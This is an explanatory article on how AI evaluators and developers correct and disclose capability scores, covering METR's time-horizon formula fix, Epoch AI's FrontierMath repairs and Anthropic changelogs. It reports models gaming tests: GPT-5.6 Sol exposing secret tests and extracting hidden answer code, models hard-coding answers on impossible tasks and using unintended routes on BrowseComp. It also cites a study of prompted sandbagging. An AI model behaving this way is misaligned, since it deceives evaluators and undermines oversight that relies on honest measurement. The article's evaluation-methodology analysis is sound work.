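# How corrected AI capability scores are disclosed, and whether outsiders can rerun them

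## What a capability score consists of and what a correction can change

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do. An evaluator gives the model a set of tasks, such as science questions, programming jobs or practice break-ins on a simulated computer network, marks the results and publishes a score. Some tests cover everyday skills like coding, while others cover skills that could do serious harm, such as attacking computer systems, helping someone make a biological weapon or working for long stretches without supervision. Companies and governments make highly consequential decisions about model releases based partly on such tests, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

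Publishers sometimes replace a score, for example because the grader rejected right answers, a question had no solution, or the model found the answer key. The old figure is then a superseded score, and the new one is a corrected score, whether or not the publisher explains the change. A corrected score raises the questions of whether a reader can see what changed and whether an outsider can check it.

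Seven organisations publish or check many of the best-known scores. Anthropic develops the Claude models, and OpenAI develops the GPT models behind ChatGPT. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation within the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, has tested the hacking skills of both companies' models. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), evaluates models under voluntary agreements with developers. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. The centre has since been renamed, as shown in the title of its web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. METR is a non-profit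 that measures the length of the tasks a model can finish on its own, in hours of skilled human work. Epoch AI is a research organisation that runs public tests and collates the results of others. The ARC Prize Foundation is a non-profit that maintains the ARC-AGI tests, whose puzzles are easy for people but were long difficult for models.

### The parts of a score

Imagine a test of ten questions and a model that answers six of them correctly, for a score of 60%. Seven things lie behind that figure:

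- the questions themselves;
- the checkpoint, meaning the one saved state of the model that took the test;
- the reasoning effort, a setting that fixes how much the model may think before it answers;
- the harness, the software that gives the model its tools, manages what it can see and collects its answers;
- the budget of text, time and computing power;
- the grader, which decides whether an answer is right;
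- the rule that turns ten results into one number.

Keep the checkpoint the same and change the other parts one at a time, going back to 60% after each change.

Question 10 refers to a data file that the test's owner forgot to attach, so nobody can solve it. If the owner drops the question, the model has six right out of nine, or 67%. If the owner attaches the file and the model then succeeds, it has seven out of ten, or 70%. Real evaluations omit questions too. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that OpenAI evaluated its o3 and o4-mini models on only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test built from real software bugs, because of trouble with the computing set-up.

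The correct answer to question 9 is 0.5, but the model wrote 1/2, and the grader marked it wrong because it compares characters. Fixing the grader raises the score to 70%. On question 3, the grader passed a solution that the model had found in a file left in its working folder. Rejecting that answer alone would lower the score to 50%. Some real graders also match text, while coding tests usually run the model's program against a set of checks. Other graders use a second language model to mark answers, and Epoch AI notes that the choice of this second model can have a sizable effect.

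Question 8 calls for a long calculation. Under a harness that lets it run code, the model answers correctly and scores 70%. On real tests of this kind, the harness can affect the score more than the choice between rival models. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collects results from SWE-bench Pro, a set of hard software-repair tasks. Six leading models scored between 41.0% and 45.9% under one standard harness. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% under that harness and 55.4% under Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product.

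That position paper uses cases chosen to support its argument. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) reports more mixed results. It measures how consistently different harnesses (which many researchers call "scaffolds") rank the same models. Reliability was 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard, where models reproduce published research, and 0.151 on OnlineMind2Web, where they use websites, though the second figure is very uncertain, with an interval from 0.004 to 0.577. The setup is less of a concern on plain question-and-answer tests. Epoch AI tried different prompts and sampling settings with gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, on the 198 science questions of GPQA-Diamond. The average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a spread too small to distinguish from chance on a test of that size.

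The model might also solve question 8 without a code tool, by thinking for longer and checking its sums. Higher reasoning effort generally raises scores but costs more, according to *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. (The network's members are the European Union and nine countries, including Britain and the United States.) The effort setting can also fail without anyone noticing. Epoch AI ran gpt-oss through an intermediary service that did not pass the setting correctly to one of the companies hosting the model, and there the model performed the same at all three effort levels.

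Question 7 is long, and the evaluator cuts the model off after a fixed number of tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes. With a larger budget the model finishes, and the score is again 70%. The token budget is one of the parts of a score that affect it most. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved results on software engineering tests by about 25%. For the strongest models on AISI's hacking tasks, raising it from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated length of task they complete 80% of the time from roughly 2 hours of skilled human work to 14. AISI argues that if the score is still rising when the tokens run out, the reported figure is a lower bound on what the model can do.

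More spending does not raise scores on every test. On HealthBench, a medical test, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget. According to a note on metrics from METR (2026), the raw score is enough when extra spending barely changes it, but the metric has to account for spending when the effect is large.

A score also depends on how the evaluator combines the results. Suppose a model attempts each of ten questions four times. It gets questions 1 to 5 right every time, question 6 twice, questions 7 and 8 once each, and questions 9 and 10 never. The same 40 answers give a score of 60% if the evaluator averages all attempts (24 of 40 are right), 80% if one success in four counts as solving a question, and 50% if all four attempts must succeed. For its index of many tests combined, Epoch AI takes a model's highest score on each test across settings such as reasoning effort, because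 it wants the upper end of what the model can do. Someone who wants to know how the model typically behaves would choose differently.

Evaluators also disagree, often without saying so, about which questions a score is meant to cover. NIST's *New Report*, on statistical guidance from February 2026, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all similar questions. The usual standard error for generalized accuracy is the standard deviation of the results divided by the square root of the number of questions. With six right out of ten, that is 0.52/√10, or about 16 percentage points. Repairing question 9 changes benchmark accuracy by ten percentage points, but the new estimate of generalized accuracy is well within the old margin of error.

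### Four reasons for a new number

The 60% on a developer's web page could become 70% for several reasons. The publisher may have fixed a mistake, like the grader that rejected the answer 1/2. The test's owner may have improved the test by rewriting vague questions or adding ten more. The developer may have run the same test on a newer checkpoint. Or the evaluator may have changed the settings, using more effort, a different harness or a bigger budget.

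Only the fixed mistake is a correction in the strict sense, because only there was the old figure wrong by the test's own rules on the day it came out. In the other cases 60% is still a true report about an older test, an older checkpoint or other settings, and 70% is a further fact to put beside it. The trouble is that the two percentages look the same in every case. Unless evaluators keep track of versions, readers may credit the model with a gain that came from a change in the test, a danger that Inspect Evals' *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* describes. (Inspect Evals is an open library, launched by AISI in 2024, that now holds more than 200 tests.)

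Inspect Evals' *Task Versioning* requires a new version number whenever a change to a test could make the same model's results non-comparable. Such changes include bug fixes, changes to scoring logic, and new questions, parameters or prompts. Readers can therefore tell from the number that the test changed, but not whether a bug was fixed or the test was redesigned. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends using one digit for significant design changes and another for bug fixes.

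A test's label stays the same when the model's checkpoint changes, so the evaluator has to record the model's version separately. Product names don't reliably identify the version. The ARC Prize Foundation tested a version of o3 before OpenAI released the model to the public. After the release, the foundation wrote that the public o3 "is a different model", in a post quoted in BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower*. Two o3 scores could therefore differ because they come from different models.

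The same change can also be a repair up to a point and a new setting beyond it, as Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* shows. Terminal-Bench 2.0 is a set of programming jobs that a model carries out inside a small isolated computer, each with recommended memory and processing power. Anthropic's set-up killed a job as soon as it exceeded the recommended amount, even briefly, and up to 6% of jobs failed, mostly for reasons unrelated to the model's ability. Anthropic then ran the same Claude model on the same tasks, with the same harness, under six levels of resources. Up to about three times the recommended amount, set-up failures fell from 5.8% to 2.1% and the score stayed within the noise. Beyond that, the score rose faster than the failures fell, because the model could now install large software packages and use heavy brute-force methods. With no limit,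 the score was 6 points higher than under the strictest setting.

Giving a job enough room for a temporary spike repairs a fault, but removing the limit entirely makes the test more generous. A publisher who announced all 6 points as a bug fix would therefore be wrong, though outsiders would find that hard to prove. They would also have little settled practice to appeal to. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* described consistent evaluation practices as only beginning to emerge.

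### What a developer gains from a change

If a publisher overwrites a wrong score with the right one, readers lose the only evidence of how far off the first figure was and whom the error favoured. That evidence matters because a developer can benefit from an error in either direction.

High scores help firms sell models. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026), an economic analysis, argues that when scores affect market access, regulation or reputation, firms have an incentive to push the design of tests towards what their own models do well, and that this incentive grows with the stakes.

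When a test measures a dangerous skill, the developer benefits from a lower score. Developers and evaluators set capability thresholds, which *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) describes as the specific level at which a capability becomes dangerous. Suppose the ten questions measure skill at breaking into computer networks, and the developer has promised stronger safeguards once a model reaches 70%. With the faulty grader, the model scores 60%, and the developer can release it under ordinary protections. Repairing the grader raises the score to 70%, which triggers the promised safeguards. On a coding test, the same repair would have given the developer a score ten points higher to advertise. Striking out the answer that the model found in its folder would instead lower both scores, making the coding result look worse but moving the hacking score to 50%, further below the threshold.

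This is also why the same paper recommends that thresholds be clearly defined and agreed on while the test is being designed, not debated during the evaluation. Picking new settings after seeing a result close to the threshold can help a developer in much the same way as moving the threshold.

How often developers give in to either temptation is much harder to establish. In *AI Sandbagging*, van der Weij, Hofstätter and colleagues (2025) showed that a deliberately low score is at least technically possible. They prompted models including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on tests of dangerous capabilities while maintaining their performance on harmless ones. The researchers gave those instructions themselves, so the result isn't evidence that a company has done so. A low score can also have more ordinary causes, such as a small budget or a harness that nobody tried to improve.

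To judge a corrected score, a reader therefore needs to know the correction's direction, size and reason. Direction alone proves little about motive, but an unexplained twenty-point fall on a hacking test shortly before a release deserves far more suspicion than a two-point rise attributed to a specific grader fault. Critics say developers have not published enough to judge even the original scores. The forum essay *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* accused OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of failing to draw out their models' full abilities in tests, and of publishing too little for outsiders to tell how large the shortfall was. It was written when OpenAI still described its models as "on the cusp" of its high-risk level in biology.

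## How a corrected score is produced

An evaluator who finds a fault in a published score can correct it in several ways. The options depend on the fault and on how much material the evaluator kept from the first run.

### Re-grading and partial reruns

Re-grading takes the least work of any repair. The evaluator grades the saved answers again with a corrected grader or answer key, without running the model again, so the repair is possible even after the developer has withdrawn the model. The evaluator needs the answers themselves, because a spreadsheet of passes and failures can't be re-graded. For a coding task, an answer may be a folder of files. If a second language model does the grading, the evaluator also needs the same version of that model, or the new grades will reflect a change of grader as well as the repair.

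Re-grading adds no new randomness, but it can add bias if the evaluator rechecks answers selectively. In the ten-question test described earlier, the grader wrongly failed question 9 and wrongly passed question 3. An evaluator who rechecks only the four failures will correct question 9, miss the error on question 3 and report 70%. Rechecking all ten answers corrects both errors and gives 60%.

If a question was wrong, re-grading usually can't help, because the saved answers respond to the wrong question. The evaluator has to run the model again on the corrected version. In a partial rerun, the evaluator repeats only the affected tasks and keeps the other results. This takes little compute, but it requires access to the same checkpoint and a record of the original settings. Otherwise the corrected score will combine results from two different models or set-ups.

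A partial rerun also gives the model another chance on the chosen questions, so the evaluator must choose them based on the fault, not the results. A model with a 50% chance of answering each of ten questions correctly gets five right on average. If the evaluator keeps the five passes and reruns the five failures, the expected score rises to 75%, although the model has not improved.

### Epoch AI's fix to FrontierMath

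Epoch AI used both procedures in one correction. FrontierMath is a collection of original mathematics problems, and the hardest 50 make up Tier 4. Two of those are public, and the reported scores come from the other 48. A model answers by submitting a short Python function that returns the solution, so Epoch AI can regrade saved answers.

On 23 January 2026, the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* recorded faults in two problems. One fault was in the grader, so Epoch AI re-graded the solutions from earlier runs and credited five entries: GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5 Pro, and GPT-5.2 at its medium, high and extra-high reasoning settings.

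The other problem's statement was wrong. Epoch AI corrected it and reran only that problem, and only for models that had scored above 10% on Tier 4. GPT-5.2 Pro solved it, as did GPT-5.2 at high effort. Epoch AI adjusted the scores and raised the test's version number to 1.1.4.

Each of the 48 problems is worth about 2.1 percentage points, so the two entries that solved both problems could gain up to 4.2 points, and the other three up to 2.1.

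The 10% cut-off falls between four right answers (8.3%) and five (10.4%). A model with four was below the cut-off, so it was not tested on the corrected problem and its score stayed at 8.3%. Solving that problem would have raised its score to 10.4%, and would have doubled the score of a model with one right answer, from 2.1% to 4.2%.

The likely losses are much smaller than these maximums. If a model solves 8% of Tier 4 problems, a reasonable guess is that it had about an 8% chance of solving this one, so skipping it lowered the model's score by about 0.2 points on average. Even among the models above the cut-off, only two entries solved it. Epoch AI's shortcut was sensible, but it leaves a small bias because the rerun could widen the gap between strong and weak models but not narrow it.

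Luck probably mattered more. GPT-5.2 solved the corrected problem at high effort but not at extra-high, where it had more room to think. One problem is too little evidence to conclude that extra thinking made the model worse. For comparison, Epoch AI gives Gemini 3 Pro's Tier 4 score as 19%, with a standard error of 6 points, nearly three times what a single problem adds to the score.

Epoch AI also found a mistake in the wording of PLD1, one of ten public problems from the easier tiers. Several models had correctly solved the misworded version. Epoch AI corrected the wording but left the public set's scores unchanged, because it publishes that set only as an illustration. That is defensible, since the headline results come from the private problems. But Epoch AI recommends the public problems' logs to readers who want to understand the test. Each public problem is worth 10 points, so someone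 who runs the corrected set could get a score 10 points away from the posted one because of this correction alone.

### Running the whole test again

Some faults affect every task, such as a bug in the harness or a token budget that cuts models off too early. The evaluator has to rerun everything, which requires the original checkpoint and a full record of the settings. The old answers are useful only for comparison.

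METR runs each model six independent times on each task, or about 1,000 runs per model, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that tracks its measurements. The runs should in theory take about a day, but the evaluation takes at least one to two weeks because the computing set-up breaks, tasks need fixing and people have to review suspicious runs.

Because of that cost, evaluators may be tempted to rerun only the models that readers care about most. In November 2025, after noticing that models increasingly ran out of tokens on FrontierMath, Epoch AI made the token budget ten times larger and reran "a selection of recent, high-performing models". The older and weaker models kept their scores from the smaller budget, which may exaggerate the progress between them and the newer models. It is hard to guess by how much, since a weak model may stop long before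 it reaches the limit.

A full rerun can also correct errors caused by technical failures. Epoch AI had listed Gemini 2.5 Pro among the models with answers marked wrong because of repeated connection failures, but removed it after the rerun under the larger budget had none. A preview version of the model is still listed, with 21 of its 290 answers on the easier tiers marked wrong for that reason. A rerun can also change the score by chance, because a model rarely gives exactly the same answers twice, so an evaluator needs repeated runs before attributing a small change to the repair.

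### METR's time horizon and the mistake in its formula

METR calculates the time horizon, its best-known figure, from task results with a statistical model, so the figure can change even if the answers stay the same. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI model completes with a 50% success rate. It measures the difficulty of the work, not how long the AI model can work. An AI model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in a few minutes.

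METR's current suite has about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Where possible, METR pays skilled people to do each task and averages the times of those who succeed. Otherwise a researcher estimates the time. The model then attempts each task several times, and METR marks every attempt as a pass or a failure. To turn these marks into a horizon, METR uses a logistic curve:

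p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the chance that the model succeeds, t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The formula simplifies to p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β). When t equals h, t/h is 1, so p is one half whatever the slope.

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon (h) of 12 hours and a slope (β) of 0.6. Its predicted chance of success is 82% on a one-hour task, 50% on a 12-hour task and 40% on a 24-hour task. METR also reports an 80% horizon, given by h × (1/4)^(1/β), which for this model is about 1 hour 11 minutes. With a slope of 1.2, the 50% horizon would still be 12 hours, but the 80% horizon would be about 3 hours 47 minutes.

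METR meant to choose the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely, giving less weight to each task from a large family of similar tasks. But its code also subtracted a penalty equal to β², which made every curve slightly too flat. Statisticians call this kind of penalty regularisation and often use it to stop a model from fitting noise.

A strong model's results come mostly from tasks shorter than its horizon, where it usually succeeds. A flatter curve through those successes falls to 50% at a longer task length, so the estimated horizon is too long. A weak model's results are mostly failures on tasks longer than its horizon, so the same flattening makes its estimated horizon too short. The penalty also lowered every model's 80% horizon.

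METR corrected the mistake on 3 March 2026. It kept the penalty in the code but raised the weight on the data from 10 to 100,000, so the penalty no longer had any practical effect. The 50% horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%.

METR's correction lowered Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon by about 17%, from 14.5 hours to 11 hours 59 minutes. The earlier figure comes from Blockchain.News' *Claude Opus 4.6 Sets New Benchmark* (2026), which on 20 February relayed a social media post about METR's result. METR notes in the update log on its tracking page that the correction "affected our measurements", but doesn't give the old values or the size of the change there. Its later analysis of the mistake explains the cause and plots the old and new values for every model. METR also lists the "modelling error correction" among its work for the quarter in its *Progress Report* (2026).

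Seventeen percent is small compared with the uncertainty METR had already acknowledged. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, an essay by a METR employee, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) quotes METR's David Rein stressing how noisy the measurement is. In January, before the fix, METR (2026) warned in a note on the limitations of time horizons that it makes little sense to care whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

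The mistake matters even though the interval is wide. Random errors partly cancel out across many models, but this one lengthened the horizons of strong models and shortened those of weak ones, making progress look faster than it was. The fall from 14.5 to 12 hours is a little over a quarter of a doubling. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the metric, found that horizons doubled about every seven months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months. At those rates, the correction removed between one and two months of apparent progress at the frontier.

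### How much freedom re-estimation leaves

Re-estimating a score requires the result of every attempt, the human time for every task and the code that combines them. It takes almost no compute, because no model has to run. METR publishes its analysis code and raw data, so outsiders can repeat the calculation even though most of the tasks are private. This lets them check whether METR applied its formula correctly, but they can't tell from a table of passes and failures whether it marked the attempts correctly.

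Many formulas are reasonable, but they give different scores. METR tried about a dozen ways of fitting the curve to Opus 4.6's results, and the 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5. A version with one slope shared by all models best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit.

The standard curve can give a model a lower score for better results. When METR edited Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded every time on tasks shorter than 15 minutes, which is strictly better than its real performance, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. In the real data, a few failures on very easy tasks make the fitted curve shallow, so it reaches 50% only at a much longer task length. Removing those failures makes the curve steeper, so it reaches 50% sooner.

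The choice of tasks affects Opus 4.6's score even more. About 15% of the suite is public, so a developer could have trained on those tasks. Excluding them cuts the model's horizon by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, while most models' horizons change by only 5–10%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised the ones that mattered most. METR suspects that the drop mainly shows how much a handful of tasks can change the result. That is plausible, because Opus 4.6 also does well on similar optimisation problems elsewhere, but both figures are still defensible and they differ by nearly five hours.

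The human completion times are uncertain too. When METR announced the current suite, it had measured times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or longer and had estimated the rest (METR, 2026). Errors in these times tend to inflate the strongest models' horizons, because METR has often overestimated the length of the tasks that appear longest. One rough adjustment lowers Opus 4.6's horizon to 7 hours 38 minutes, though METR warns against relying on the exact number.

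Removing the penalty was a correction, because the code didn't do what METR had said it did. Switching to private tasks or a different curve would be a change of method. Either change could move Opus 4.6's horizon by more than the correction did, so an analyst who tried every option and published only the result they preferred could distort the score more than the original bug did.

### Failed connections and cheating

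An evaluator can also change a score by changing how it counts attempts that went wrong, such as those cut off by a lost connection. When this happened to Gemini 3 Pro, Epoch AI retried the problem at least ten times and marked the answer wrong if the retries also failed. Three of the 48 Tier 4 problems were marked wrong this way. The model solved nine problems, for a score of 19%. It would have scored 20% if the three lost problems were excluded, and 25% if it had solved all three.

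Epoch AI has handled failed requests in different ways. For Grok 4, it sent failed requests on Tier 4 straight to scoring, where they were generally marked wrong, which can only lower a score. These errors affected 8 of the 48 problems. For DeepSeek-V3.2, whose host had a very high error rate, it drew a random sample of 100 problems from the easier tiers and retried them until they finished. Using a sample widens the margin of error, but retrying avoids penalising the model for connection failures.

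Cheating is harder to handle, because a cheating attempt usually looks like a success. To mark it as a failure, the evaluator must have saved the transcript, and someone must read it. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag possible cheating, and several people review the flagged runs before METR settles the scores. This takes skilled labour, and any cheating the reviewers miss still counts as a success. Marking cheating as failure can also understate a model's ability, since a model that cheated might have been able to do the task honestly.

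In June 2026, these problems overwhelmed METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated more often, as far as METR could detect, than any public model it had tested in its standard harness. In some attempts the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's secret tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. From the same set of attempts, METR (2026) calculated three time horizons:

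| How METR counted the cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | — |

All three rows cover the same model, tasks and attempts and differ only in how cheating is treated, yet the highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, 11.3 hours puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, while 270 hours is nearly seven full working weeks.

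The gap is so large because METR has few long tasks, and none over 30 hours. Counting a few long tasks as successes instead of failures can move the point where the curve crosses 50% far beyond the longest task in the suite. The upper two estimates are therefore for task lengths that METR never tested. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval runs to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

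METR doesn't regard any of the three horizons as a reliable measure of what GPT-5.6 Sol can do. It still judged that the model did not reach the Critical threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based that judgement instead on other test scores OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

Suppose a developer had promised stronger safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 50 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol would be below that threshold if the evaluator counted cheating attempts as failures, and above it if the evaluator discarded them or counted them as successes. Someone free to choose the rule after seeing the results could therefore choose the outcome, and could give a respectable reason for any of the three rules. They could count cheating as failure because it isn't the skill under test, discard the attempts because they reveal little about honest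 ability, or give the model credit because breaking into its own test takes real skill.

METR guarded against this by keeping its usual rule and publishing the alternatives. The rule was also older than the model. METR added GPT-5.4 to its tracking page in April 2026, and Smith, in a news article labelled as AI-generated, reported that GPT-5.4 had a horizon of about 5.7 hours when attempts to manipulate the test were counted as failures. Fixing a rule in advance prevents an evaluator from picking a convenient result, but it doesn't make the 11.3-hour figure accurate. To get an accurate figure, METR would have to close the loopholes and rerun the affected tasks to see whether the model can complete them without cheating. Clearer instructions might also help, since METR believes the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often models cheat.

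METR has since moved on from this set of tasks. In November 2026 it published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America, the update adds tasks that are more open-ended and tasks that would take people far longer. Longer tasks should make it easier to find the point where a strong model starts to fail, though METR will still have to decide what to do when the model cheats on them.

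## Corrections that developers record in a changelog

METR recorded its formula fix in a dated log on its website. AI developers can record corrections in a system card, the document that reports a model's tests and safety findings. Anthropic opens many of its cards with a changelog, a dated list of changes since publication. When a score changes, the entry usually gives the old and new figures, and often a reason.

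Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 had no changelog when it came out in early February. Anthropic added entries dated 6 and 10 February within a week, and two more by March. Many of the changes are trivial, such as making capitalization in footnotes consistent, but one reworded a safety commitment. The card originally described a promise to write sabotage risk reports for "all future models" more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. On 10 February Anthropic changed this to "all future frontier models", explaining that this matched the commitment as first made. A week later it released Claude Sonnet 4.6, which it doesn't class as a frontier model, with a short sabotage assessment instead of a full report. Without the changelog, someone reading the March edition would not know that the card had described a broader promise.

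Another entry from 10 February changes a score on MMMU-Pro, a test of college-level questions about images, from 70.7% to 70.6%. It gives no reason and doesn't name the model. In the section it refers to, 70.6% is the score of the older Claude Opus 4.5, so the correction applies to that model rather than the one the card is about.

### Checking the BrowseComp corrections

BrowseComp is a test of 1,266 questions that a model answers by searching the web. On 6 March 2026 Anthropic lowered two BrowseComp scores for Opus 4.6 and two in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6, because an improved detection system had found answers that the models reached by unintended routes. For each model, one score was for working alone and the other was for a multi-agent set-up, in which one copy of the model plans the work and hands the searching to other copies.

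Because Anthropic published the old and new scores to two decimal places, anyone can convert them into numbers of questions. For Opus 4.6 working alone, 83.97% of 1,266 is 1,063 right answers, and 83.73% is 1,060. The model therefore lost three answers, which is the number Anthropic reports marking wrong. The same calculation works for the other three pairs:

| Model and set-up | Superseded score (right answers) | Corrected score (right answers) | Loss implied by the percentages | Loss reported in the changelog |
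|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, alone | 83.97% (1,063) | 83.73% (1,060) | 3 | 3 |
| Opus 4.6, multi-agent | 86.81% (1,099) | 86.57% (1,096) | 3 | 3 (11 flagged, 8 still right) |
| Sonnet 4.6, alone | 74.72% (946) | 74.01% (937) | 9 | 9 |
| Sonnet 4.6, multi-agent | 82.62% (1,046) | 82.07% (1,039) | 7 | 6 (11 flagged, 5 still right) |

Three pairs agree exactly, but the last is off by one. Rounding can't explain the difference, because one question is worth about 0.08 percentage points and the scores are precise to 0.01. If Sonnet 4.6 had lost six answers, its corrected score would be 82.15%.

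There are several innocent explanations. Someone may have miscounted, so that four of the flagged answers stayed right instead of five, or the detector flagged twelve answers instead of eleven. An answer outside the flagged group may also have changed from right to wrong when Anthropic recalculated the score. If some of the eleven answers had already counted as wrong before the correction, the loss would be smaller than six. The changelog doesn't include the list of flagged questions or their results before and after the correction, which an outsider would need to find the cause.

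A one-question discrepancy is no reason to distrust the score. For a score of about 82% on 1,266 questions, the standard error is roughly one percentage point, so even the whole correction is smaller than the chance variation expected in an outside rerun. Still, the check was possible only because Anthropic kept the old scores. The multi-agent section in the body of the Opus 4.6 card gives only the new result, rounded to 86.6%.

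Rounding also limits how precisely outsiders can check a correction. On 17 February Anthropic lowered Opus 4.6's score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, from 53.1% to 53.0% after finding three more cases of cheating. A score of 53.1% could mean 1,327 or 1,328 right answers, and 53.0% could mean 1,324 to 1,326. The loss could therefore be anywhere from one to four answers, which is consistent with Anthropic's count of three but doesn't confirm it.

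### Two treatments of the same fault

For the multi-agent BrowseComp scores, Anthropic blocked the unintended routes and reran the affected questions, and the models kept credit for any they still got right. For the single-agent scores, it marked the flagged answers wrong. It discloses this in both changelogs.

Marking an answer wrong takes less work than rerunning the question, but it probably lowers the score too much. In the multi-agent reruns, Opus 4.6 still solved 8 of its 11 flagged questions and Sonnet 4.6 still solved 5 of 11 by Anthropic's count. If the models working alone had done equally well on a second attempt, Opus 4.6 would have kept about two of its three flagged answers and Sonnet 4.6 about four of its nine. Their scores would then be about 83.9% and 74.3%, rather than 83.73% and 74.01%. This estimate is rough because the multi-agent set-up is stronger and the flagged questions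 may differ in difficulty.

The difference in treatment also widens a lead reported in the Opus 4.6 card. Anthropic reports that the multi-agent set-up beats the best single-agent one by 2.8 percentage points, or 36 questions. If Anthropic had marked all 11 flagged multi-agent answers wrong too, the lead would have been 2.2 points, or 28 questions.

Anthropic also rechecked only the best-scoring single-agent configuration of each model. A chart in the Opus 4.6 card shows how the model's BrowseComp accuracy rises as the total token limit grows from 1 million to 10 million. Anthropic corrected only the highest score on that chart, so the others may still include answers reached by unintended routes. The effect is probably small, since the recheck removed only three answers from the top score. But readers who use the chart to see how much the extra tokens helped are now comparing a checked score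 with unchecked ones.

The corrected scores could still be too high. The improved detection system caught cases that the first one missed, and a third version might catch more.

### A corrected number above an old conclusion

The largest correction in Anthropic's changelogs concerns how often a model cheats, which reflects behaviour more than ability. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 includes a test called Claude Code Impossible Tasks, a set of programming tasks that can't be completed honestly, for example because one of the checks contains a bug. The model isn't told this. Ideally it reports the problem, but it may instead pass the checks by writing the expected answer directly into its code.

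Anthropic ran the tasks once with minimal instructions and once with an extra prompt that asked for a general solution and told the model to say so if the task was unreasonable or the checks were wrong. In the original card of May 2025, Anthropic reported that Opus 4 cheated on 5% of tasks with this prompt and Sonnet 4 on 10%. The corrected rates are 19% for Opus 4 and 7% for Sonnet 4, which reverses the order of the two models.

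Anthropic first published the correct figures on 5 August 2025, in a footnote to its *System Card Addendum* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.1, an updated version of Opus 4. It corrected the original Opus 4 card four weeks later, on 2 September. Until then, the original card still showed the wrong rate and had no reference to the addendum.

The September changelog gives the date of the earlier correction and refers readers to a footnote with the old and new rates. The footnote attributes the change to an error in Opus 4's original number but doesn't explain the error. The rates without the extra prompt also changed, from 47% to 51% for Opus 4 and from 45% to 51% for Sonnet 4. Anthropic calls these changes minor and attributes them to a larger sample. It doesn't repeat the old values, so readers have to look them up in the May edition.

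Anthropic corrected the table but not the caption below it. The September caption still says that Opus 4 "performed best" with the extra prompt, and that the prompt cut cheating by a factor of more than nine for Opus 4 and 4.5 for Sonnet 4. Those ratios come from the May figures. With the corrected figures, the factors are 2.7 for Opus 4 and 7.3 for Sonnet 4. The caption also suggests that Opus 4 may be easier to steer than Sonnet 4, but the corrected figures suggest the opposite.

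A summary figure in the September edition probably also predates the correction. The edition reports that Opus 4 showed 67% less of this cheating on average than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. A plain average of the table's six columns gives a reduction of 68% with the May figures and 61% with the corrected ones. Anthropic doesn't explain how it calculated the average, but a plain average fits the Opus 4.1 addendum, which reports the same average cheating rate for Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. The plain averages of their six columns are also equal.

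A developer that changes a score also has to find and update every sentence, chart and average that depends on it. A changelog entry that mentions only the score doesn't show whether the developer did this. Missed updates matter because many readers read the conclusion and skip the table.

### Replaced charts and misreported settings

Some entries record a change without giving numbers. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, an entry dated 24 November 2025 records a new chart of scores on ARC-AGI-1, the first of the ARC Prize Foundation's puzzle tests. The chart replaces scores on the public test set with scores that the foundation reported on a semi-private set, which Anthropic did not train on.

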